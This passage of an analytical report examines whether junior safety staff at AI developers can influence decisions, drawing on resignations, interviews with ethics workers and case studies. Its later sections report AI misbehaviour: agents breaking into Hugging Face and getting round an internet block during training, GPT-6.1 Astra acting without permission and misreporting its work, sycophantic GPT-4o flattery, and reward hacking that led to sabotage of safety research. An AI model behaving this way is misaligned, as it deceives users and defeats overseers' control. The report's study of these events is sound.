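In his resignation thread, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would in future, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also said that the company's attitude to OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessively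 paranoid, which could help to justify pushing ahead. That would be an example of work distorting judgement, although it is one person's impression after four months at the company.

None of these accounts mentions Anthropic rejecting a proposal from Coxon, so his case is poor evidence about whether insiders can get proposals adopted. By leaving, he gave up his first Anthropic shares, which were due in two months, but he kept his shares in OpenAI.

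Several colleagues who stayed agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe, and that he thought the risk from present models was low. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Hubinger a serving executive. His LinkedIn profile gives a lower rank, leader of the alignment stress-testing team, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

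Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves). He says he stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, working at a developer doesn't simply make people complacent, but frightened people can still find reasons to keep working there.

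According to The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public." Coxon made a similar point when he rejected the label of whistleblower on the grounds that he had revealed no company secrets. His case complicates Rogero's doubts about access and evidence, because his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight even though he had no secret document or special clearance. An ordinary employee can apparently attract wide attention just by reporting what colleagues believe.

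### What changed after he left

It is much harder to say whether the attention changed any decisions. Within days, Altman and Amodei both called for a slower pace. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Altman also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, citing growing worries about AI safety as his main reason.

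The headline of *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, credits Coxon's thread with the delay, but the article leaves open whether he caused it or only prompted the announcement of a delay that OpenAI had already planned.

Other causes preceded his resignation, including the Hugging Face break-in. More than 100 technology companies had signed a letter in late August about preparing for superintelligence. Two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, also report that Altman and other OpenAI leaders issued public warnings a few days before Anthropic's staff did.

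The evidence is strongest that Coxon affected what other employees were willing to say, because Hubinger and Marks were responding directly to him. Showing that he also changed company policy would require internal records of what the executives intended before 8 September, or a credible account from one of them that the thread changed their mind. Amodei has said he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees, but he could have held the same views a week earlier.

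### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI later that month after three and a half years. Reports differ on his rank. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of Safety Systems but also lists Johannes Heidecke as that team's head. *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives him the narrower title of head of the Safety Systems transparency team.

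The narrower title fits Robinson's known duties better. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, and Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* adds that he oversaw the Preparedness Framework. There is no sign that the chief executive had delegated final decisions on releases to him, so he was probably junior in the sense used here, although he had more standing than Coxon. It is unknown whether he had a senior sponsor.

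In an essay for The Atlantic explaining his decision, Robinson wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Before companies build much more capable models, he wants new science to ensure that those models make safe decisions, as Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports.

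Robinson knew he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were so busy with their current projects that they had little time for anything larger. He concluded that outside pressure had to be part of the answer. His account is better evidence about the limits of inside influence than anything in Coxon's thread, because he had spent years doing safety work. A list of rejected warnings would miss this kind of failure, since it would leave out proposals that nobody had time to write.

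OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its safety measures and could stop training or delay a release when necessary. It did not address Robinson's complaint that the people doing the safety work had no time to change how the company worked.

### What a person gives up by leaving

People who leave can still criticise the company, but they can't put a safeguard into its models. They also stop seeing unreleased models and internal tests, so what they know soon goes out of date. At a Stanford event after his resignation, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He didn't rule out going back. But he had worked on pretraining, so he was comparing his resignation with a job he hadn't had. Rogero could count the loss of a pretraining researcher as a gain in itself.

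Some people who leave keep doing similar work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. He can't install safeguards at Anthropic from there. But if AI developers keep their promise to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, researchers who leave for such jobs will lose less.

Another objection is that somebody else will take the job. A commenter on Ellen's essay expected the replacement to be less skilled and less worried about safety, while the company would get almost as much credit for having a safety team. Ellen accepts part of this and says he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join, because they would make it harder for the company to look responsible. His argument depends on outsiders noticing and stepping in, since otherwise the company would just have a worse safety team.

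The argument about replacements weakens both the case for staying and the case for leaving. If the next person does the job equally well, leaving removes neither the protection nor the good name, and a researcher who stays can't claim much credit for either. The choice between them matters most for people who are hard to replace.

The same commenter thought worried engineers might do more good outside the safety team, because colleagues can easily dismiss an "AI safety person" whose job is to worry. Coxon's thread fits this suggestion, although he reached such a wide audience only after he quit.

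A resignation, like Rogero's single warning, can be used only once. Coxon has already resigned from Anthropic, but an employee who stays can still resign next year, when she may know more. She may also keep putting it off. Ellen doesn't want people to wait until the companies are close to disaster, because by then their market and political power would be entrenched. The employee could guard against delay by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the release of a model that had failed one of the company's own safety tests.

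At Stanford, Coxon also claimed that AI developers give only "lip service to slowing down", to prevent a mass exodus of staff. If so, employees who might still leave have some leverage, which is why supporters of collective action want them to stay and organise. By Coxon's account, though, the threat of departures has so far produced little more than statements from the companies.

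## What workplace studies show about acting without a sponsor

Coxon and Robinson each described one company after deciding to leave it. Researchers have also interviewed larger groups of technology workers who tried to change a product without the power to order it. Most of these workers worried about biased algorithms or privacy rather than catastrophic risk, but they were in much the same position as junior safety staff.

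### Who took part

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020) asked people working on "responsible AI" how their organisations helped or hindered them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023) studied what stopped such staff from getting their recommendations adopted. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024) studied whether the work of such staff changed the products. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (*It's about power*, 2023) recruited more broadly, from software engineers of any kind who had had an ethical concern about their work.

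| Study | Evidence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviews at 19 organisations, late 2019 | Responsible AI staff, 11 of whom did this work as volunteers on top of their jobs |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviews, and about 40 hours at industry talks and events in 2022 | Mostly current or former AI ethics workers |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 interviews at 8 companies, February to July 2023 | Engineers, product managers and researchers working on AI ethics |
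| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey responses, May to August 2022, and 21 interviews | Software engineers, mostly outside the largest technology companies |

All of this evidence comes from people's own accounts of what happened to them, and the managers who turned them down generally don't give their side. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so some of the most serious stories may be missing. Contented staff who saw no reason to talk may be missing too. Researchers can use samples like these to learn how proposals fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

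In a larger survey from 2024, researchers in Oslo found that over half of 421 software developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This gives only a rough idea of how common the underlying worry is, because the survey covered developers in general, and some who regretted a project may never have objected to it.

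### How the risk ends up with one person

The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely met open hostility, and most engineers and product managers said they would be happy to help. Problems arose when helping required time or money. Leaders had set up the ethics teams but usually hadn't given them the authority to require changes before a launch, or enough people and data to test for problems. A former engineer, given the pseudonym Morgan, said that sometimes no vice president was "willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch.

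Without authority, staff had to rely on persuasion. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure the right people were in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, needed help from engineers but couldn't message them too often without damaging the relationship. The outcome depended heavily on whom they dealt with. Ethics workers put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't, so those teams could end up with the least scrutiny.

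The ethics staff were also trying to persuade people whom the company judged by other results. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any large change would mean missing the launch date.

Companies measured success by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and had no comparable number for harm avoided. James was an intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving activity on its platform alone than by limiting it. He didn't think he ever saw such evidence, and without it the company carried on as before. When a company requires this kind of proof before it will change course, unclear evidence always favors carrying on. OpenAI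 paused some work on Astra without such proof, but its executives had themselves decided to be careful.

Frequent reorganisations undid some of the persuasion. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had already tried. An ethics worker who had spent months getting to know a product team could lose those contacts when the company reorganised.

When no rule requires a check, it happens only if somebody insists on it, and that person gets the blame for the delay. Her promotion may depend on the numbers that the delay would hurt. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem around a launch, and he would have no protection if he blew the whistle. He said this pressure fell on people who were "often not senior enough to be making those decisions".

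Participants thought that people from marginalised groups carried the most risk. Ayesha, who is Black, said that the people who saw the work as a vocation had often faced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening, and she did so in an engineering culture that tolerated tearing people down. Many participants cited the 2020 departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, as evidence of what could happen. Ali and colleagues didn't compare rates of promotion or dismissal, so the size of the difference is unknown, but it is plausible that people who feel obliged to speak up more often also take more risks.

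A director at a large technology company told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. However, academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some proposals fail because nobody with power over the product knows about them.

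### Selling an issue to management

The management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford called this kind of persuasion "issue selling" in 1993. Top managers can pay attention to only a few of their company's problems, so the people below them compete for that attention, and how they present an issue and whom they bring with them matter. Dutton and Ashford were writing mainly about middle managers, who usually have more standing than a junior researcher. Rakova and colleagues use a related idea, Debra Meyerson's "tempered radical", who changes a company through small, persistent steps while remaining a respected member of it.

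Employees often present an ethical problem as a practical one. Kate, a participant in Ali's study, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another researcher, who spoke to Widder and colleagues, was working on software to identify people in photographs and worried about surveillance. He told his managers this, but he also argued that the team was too small for the job and should build an easier system that checks whether two photographs show the same person. The project changed direction. He doesn't mention a sponsor and probably didn't need one, because his alternative was easier to build.

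In the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, the prospect of breaking a law moved product teams more effectively than anything else. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. The lawyer in effect becomes the sponsor, but only for problems that a law covers or soon will. Relying on lawyers can also change what an ethics team works on. Some participants complained that compliance had taken over their team's goals and left too little time for other work, such as explaining a model's decisions to its users.

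In a crisis, companies temporarily gave ethics staff much more freedom. One engineer found product teams easier to work with during elections and public unrest, when a mistake could embarrass the company. For one such period, the engineer built a tool that distinguished between kinds of sensitive content, and it led to a broader project afterwards. Staff can have something ready before a crisis begins. Nanda hopes that safety frameworks will create a similar demand without a crisis.

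Some staff started by gathering evidence. One of Rakova's participants took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to important colleagues to build support. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment, and their findings prompted the company to create a full-time team. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that staff without authority can start something lasting. Somebody with a budget must still have approved the new teams, but Rakova and colleagues don't say who. The volunteers sometimes risked their careers, and many had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews.

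Seniority helped a great deal in getting concerns heard, even among people doing the same kind of work. Several of Rakova's participants said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems, but said that more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny.

### Why measuring is easier than fixing

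Ethics staff can also build their tests into software that everybody already uses. Some people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed added fairness measures to the platform where engineers compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the results without asking for them. Staff who do this ask very little of their colleagues, as Shlegeris recommends for his ten worried employees. But one engineer said about such a measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

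Across the eight companies, staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't disrupt anyone's plans, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. This fits the argument that junior staff can get an overnight check adopted more easily than an approval step. It is also evidence against the hope that the check will lead to an approval step, since the engineers could see the measurements and still ignore them.

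Some participants thought their job was to provide accurate information and that product managers, who also had to consider cost and usefulness, should make the final decision. One applied scientist agreed, despite being frustrated with teams that compromised on ethics to move faster.

Others wanted a review that every product had to pass before release. At some companies the review was optional at first, and ethics staff asked product teams to take part. It later became compulsory, with support from leadership. Making it compulsory gave ethics staff more power in negotiations with product teams, but it depended on having a sponsor.

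Even when a review was compulsory, the reviewers didn't make the final decision. One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined release procedures, joined a major launch three months before the date and summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another dispute, the scientist's team wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain sensitive requests. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it saw as a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The scientist's team had partly succeeded without authority, but the product team had decided which limits to accept.

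Sponsors also paid for much of the work. Participants at several companies said that backing from particular leaders had brought them money and staff, and that friendly executives had helped them win arguments with product teams. This made them dependent on a few people. One participant said a team's work could disappear overnight, and several participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after their interviews.

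Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version a company can release. Staff can get a measure adopted if it also keeps the company out of court, improves the product or limits a scandal. A product manager working on fairness said that if a measure seriously damaged the product and there was no legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

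### When managers refuse a fix

Some of the engineers who spoke to Widder and colleagues had found a bug, some objected to a feature or a whole product, and a few objected to their company's purpose. One engineer noticed an error affecting the safety of construction cranes. Several high-profile crane accidents had already made everybody nervous, and the company responded enthusiastically, investigated, and found a mistake in the data.

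Engineers who objected to a feature had a harder time, even when they suggested a simple fix. One engineer's manager wanted an app to track employees' locations, although most employees had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed switching off the tracking whenever they left the work site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused the fix because it was too much work.

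Another engineer warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly prevent some people from getting flood insurance, and suggested flagging borderline cases for review. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

These two cases are a problem for the view that useful technical work earns influence. A supporter could reply that both engineers had only proposed a fix, and that finished code is harder to refuse. Finished code might have helped with the tracking app, where the manager objected to the effort, but probably not with the insurance software, because the client didn't think there was a problem.

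At the far end of the scale, an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, because he would have been asking the founders to close the business. A safety researcher who wants her company to stop training more capable models is closer to his position, while one who wants a better filter on a model is closer to the crane engineer's.

Some engineers got results by refusing to do the work. One believed that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, and told his manager to write him up or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Resigning had less predictable results. One engineer who quit heard that the client had cancelled the project, but another saw the company hire a replacement and wished he had stayed and done the job badly. These cases fit the argument that leverage comes from being hard to replace.

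An engineer's ability to refuse depended partly on her private circumstances. Savings or supportive parents made refusing easier, while children or medical conditions made it harder. An engineer on a work visa might have to leave the country if she lost her job and didn't quickly find another. The survey respondents had been writing code for 17 years on average, so inexperience doesn't explain their lack of power.

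*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on a different set of interviews with 40 developers, is more hopeful. It reports that developers have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons in the systems they work on, and often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. This is compatible with the earlier finding if their authority covers choices within their own tasks but not choices that affect the budget or the launch date.

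Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, have the power to veto an AI system, whatever the commercial cost. The groups thought individual employees could exercise the veto through whistleblower protections, but whistleblower laws such as SB 53 don't let an employee stop a launch.

### How far this applies to frontier AI developers

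The last of these interviews took place in July 2023, before Anthropic published the first safety framework and more than two years before California passed SB 53. The companies in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues mainly sold software to businesses or ran social media platforms. Unlike most of the ethics workers, a safety tester at OpenAI today has written danger thresholds and a review that certain releases must pass. She can also use the company's Raising Concerns Policy.

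Staff members' influence also depends on the kind of harm they warn about. Ethics staff struggled because product leaders thought the harms they described were hypothetical. A tester can show an executive a model breaking into a computer, which is more persuasive than a chart of error rates. But a researcher who fears that a future model will deceive its developers has the same difficulty as the ethics staff, perhaps a worse one, because she may have no victims to point to.

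Other conditions at AI developers look similar to those in the workplace studies. OpenAI moved its safety work around the organisation in 2026, and Robinson complained that current projects left his colleagues no time for larger changes. Participants in the 2023 interviews already said their companies were rushing generative AI into products, and some had known about problems that later made the news. Shah and Nanda, who work at a frontier developer, give much the same advice about choosing measures that need few resources and are useful to other teams.

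The biggest similarity is that product leaders and executives still make the decision. These studies are therefore probably a good guide to why a junior researcher's proposal stalls at a frontier developer, even if the new rules and some AI researchers' greater bargaining power make this less common.

### What insiders report

There is much less evidence from inside the frontier developers. *Call on AI Companies*, a post urging developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former employees. Many didn't know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". The law helps least against that kind of punishment, because it is hard to prove in court that someone was given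 a dull assignment or left off an invitation list for raising a concern.

The campaigners had a reason to emphasise bad experiences, but they had an "okay" impression of at least one company's system. They said neither they nor the insiders really knew how well any of the systems worked.

A survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) designed with Coventry University could provide more systematic evidence. It is for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their company evaluates concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't intend to compare companies, and respondents needn't name their employer. The results may therefore show how common mistrust is, but not which developers have given staff reason for it.

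AIWI has also reviewed the cases of six publicly named AI whistleblowers, and these look more encouraging. The whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case the company changed something. For example, Shane Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft has since updated some of its safety features, though it never took the product off the market.

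AIWI cautions that its findings apply only to named whistleblowers, which excludes people who kept quiet after their company ignored them. The six cases also involved internal complaints followed by external escalation, so they can't show what a junior researcher would achieve through internal channels alone.

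## Which safety proposals and warnings were adopted and which were overruled

Studies of other technology companies help explain why proposals stall, but they don't cover what happened to particular warnings at OpenAI or Anthropic. For a few proposals and warnings at those two companies, enough is public to trace how the company answered, and sometimes what happened afterward.

### The emails about monitoring

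Some months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would be released on time. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman revealed the exchange in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, published in the New York Times at the end of September.

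The reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt about the request or the answer, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not deny the exchange in his published comments. What OpenAI did next is less certain. The two employees said that it added no security protocols, according to the longer version of the article in the Indian newspaper DT Next. Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that it needed to move faster, and said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

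OpenAI's executives read the two employees' warning and overruled it, giving a reason for carrying on, so the headline's claim that OpenAI ignored the employees is not strictly accurate. A formal channel such as a hotline to the board would have let the employees warn someone else, but the executives they had already warned had the power to act.

The employees' ranks are unknown, as is whether any executive took their side. Staff told the reporters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved, but that doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply. It is also unclear whether the employees wanted something as minor as an overnight check of the logs or something that would have delayed every test, though the executives evidently thought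 it would take time.

Better monitoring might have greatly shortened the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. By September, OpenAI had stronger safeguards. When an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access on 20 September and reached a public chatbot, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The July attack lasted about three days, so an equally fast response could have ended it on the first day.

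This comparison favours the two employees, though, because OpenAI knew much more about what to look for in September than in the spring. Even then, its monitoring was far from complete, and a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

The two emails weren't the only complaints. Two OpenAI employees (possibly the same two) told the reporters that staff had raised concerns about model testing for months, and had also asked about weaknesses in the software used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time. OpenAI may therefore have adopted some of these suggestions late, but the article doesn't say which.

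Outsiders who reported security flaws had a similar experience. In September, Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation, told OpenAI about a bug that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. His team used the company's official reporting programme, without result. Wardle then contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. They responded, the report reached the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the bug.

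Wardle's case is unusually close to a controlled comparison because the flaw and the evidence stayed the same and only the recipient changed. It suggests that a personal contact who has authority can help a lot, even where a formal channel exists. But Wardle isn't an employee, and a bug is easier to agree about than a testing policy.

Stuckey was less receptive in July, when the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. He called it "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

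### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. DT Next attributes the decision to security concerns raised by the company's researchers. Staff appear to have given OpenAI another warning that would delay a product, and this time the company acted on it.

Neither Mint nor Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* gives the names or ranks of the people who found the problems. Mint credits OpenAI's safety team, and Digital Trends credits researchers. The only person to explain the decision publicly was Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems, the part of the company that tests models, and so is not an example of a junior employee. It is unknown who first argued for shelving the model, whether Jain agreed at once, or who made the final decision.

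Jain said that Astra had more trouble than its predecessor with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI considered the level of deception high.

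Astra had these faults, but it was also less prone to "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult. A persistent agent is more useful to customers but also more likely to look for a way around a deliberate obstacle. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain described this as a trade-off and said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

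Cost doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted this warning and rejected the earlier one. Shelving a flagship model was almost certainly more expensive than monitoring some tests more closely. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. If junior staff do best with cheap proposals, the two employees who asked for closer monitoring should have had the better chance.

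One likely reason is that the concerns about Astra came out of tests that OpenAI runs before a release, so somebody had to read the results and decide what to do about them. Researchers with a bad test result don't have to persuade anyone that the question deserves attention. The two employees, by contrast, were criticising how the company ran its tests, and no launch depended on an answer to their emails.

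Timing probably mattered at least as much as the tests. The emails came before the Hugging Face attack, and the Astra decision came after it, at the end of a month in which Altman had called for a slower pace and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The same executives might have rejected the Astra findings in March. Two decisions, one before the attack and one after, are too few to separate the effect of the tests from that of the alarm over the attack.

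OpenAI also gave up less than the headlines suggested. It kept the underlying model, which it plans to refine for later versions of GPT-6 while it investigates what went wrong. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which the original GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Researchers seem to be in a much stronger position when they find a fault before a launch than after.

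Jackson expects some people to dismiss the decision as a stunt to make the model sound powerful. He doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks governments should make such decisions, since nothing obliges a private company to make the same choice next time. Like the public, the researchers who found the problems depend on the executives to respect the result.

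### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

OpenAI hadn't always treated deception as a reason to cancel a release. An episode in 2025 helps to explain how that changed.

In April of that year, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

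OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model update led to more flattering answers. During the last stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, so this signal probably favoured agreeable answers. Together with other changes, it seems to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

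Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated tests and let a small number of users try the new version, and both sets of results looked good. It had also asked experienced model designers to spend time talking to the model, which the company internally called a "vibe check". Some of the designers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, although it had researchers studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on chatbots.

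The company therefore had to choose between the numbers and its testers' impressions. It chose the numbers and later called this "the wrong call". Companies seldom admit in public that they were wrong to overrule their own experts, so this is the best-documented case of an AI developer rejecting a warning. It is unknown who made the decision or whether any executive supported the testers.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The New York Times gave a different account in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. According to The Decoder's summary of that investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible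 for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. But users who tried the version, labelled "HH" internally, came back to ChatGPT more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* likewise says that the company overruled the team because of the figures on returning users.

Both sides have a reason to slant their account. A company facing angry users looks better if it missed a vague hint than if it rejected a clear warning, and former employees may remember their warnings as sharper than they were. The number of interviews makes the second account hard to dismiss. Both accounts could also be accurate if the team used the word "sycophantic" in discussion but nobody entered it in the formal test record. In that case, the lesson for junior staff is to put their warnings in writing.

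The investigation also helps explain why OpenAI gave the numbers more weight than testers' unease. Under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, the share of users who came back each day or week had become a main measure of the product's success. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the company's interest in this figure, saying that people return because ChatGPT is useful to them, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. That is often true, but the figure couldn't distinguish a useful chatbot from a flattering one.

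After withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed its rules in the testers' favour. It admitted that it had mostly used its tests for deception and made-up answers to track progress, not to block launches directly. It promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch from then on, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user figures looked good. It also added a test for sycophancy to its release process.

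Almost 17 months later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was deceptive. There is no public evidence that the 2025 rule caused this decision, but it is the sort of rule that Astra's testers would have needed. The GPT-4o testers may eventually have had more influence than they did in April 2025. If so, they gained it through a public failure that proved them right, which they could hardly have planned.

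### A promise of computing power

The staff in both of these disputes with executives had no known sponsor, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had, at least initially, one of the most powerful sponsors in the company.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over the next four years. The team was led by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member of OpenAI.

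The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20 units over four years, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If the company was using 250 units a year by the second year, five units would be 2% of the total. The wording also didn't specify when the team would get its share, so OpenAI could have held most of it back until the fourth year without breaking the promise.

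Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the Superalignment team's requests for more processors, even though the team had never used close to the computing power it was promised. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

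The evidence for the promise is excellent because OpenAI published it. The accounts of the refusals come from unnamed sources, but Leike's on-the-record statement supports them. No public breakdown shows how much computing power the team received, and OpenAI could say that other teams later used computing power for the same purpose.

Between the promise and the refusals, Sutskever lost his board seat and largely disappeared from the company's daily work. This followed Altman's return to the company, after Sutskever and other board members had voted to fire him in November 2023. The team probably suffered as a result, although a company short of processors might have squeezed the team's budget anyway. A promise that depends on one person's standing may lapse soon after that person loses it. This one would have been harder to forget if it had been a specific yearly amount in a budget that somebody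 else had to defend.

This case also shows why the word "adopted" needs care. Anyone counting safety proposals at the end of July 2023 would have recorded the 20% promise as one of the industry's greatest successes.

### A training method from a fellowship

The clearest success by junior people is inoculation prompting, a method that came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in 2025.

When a model learns to write code, a program tests its work and rewards code that passes. Some models learn to cheat, for instance by making the tests end early with a false report of success. This is the reward hacking that Nanda wants developers to monitor. Developers can repair the tests, but a capable model may find faults that nobody has noticed.

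*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that such cheating can have wider effects. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the coding tasks Anthropic had used for real models. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases.

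In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that cheating on a task is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is doing what it was told, so it doesn't learn that it is a system that breaks rules. When people later use the model without that instruction, it behaves better. In the Anthropic study, this reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in almost every training task.

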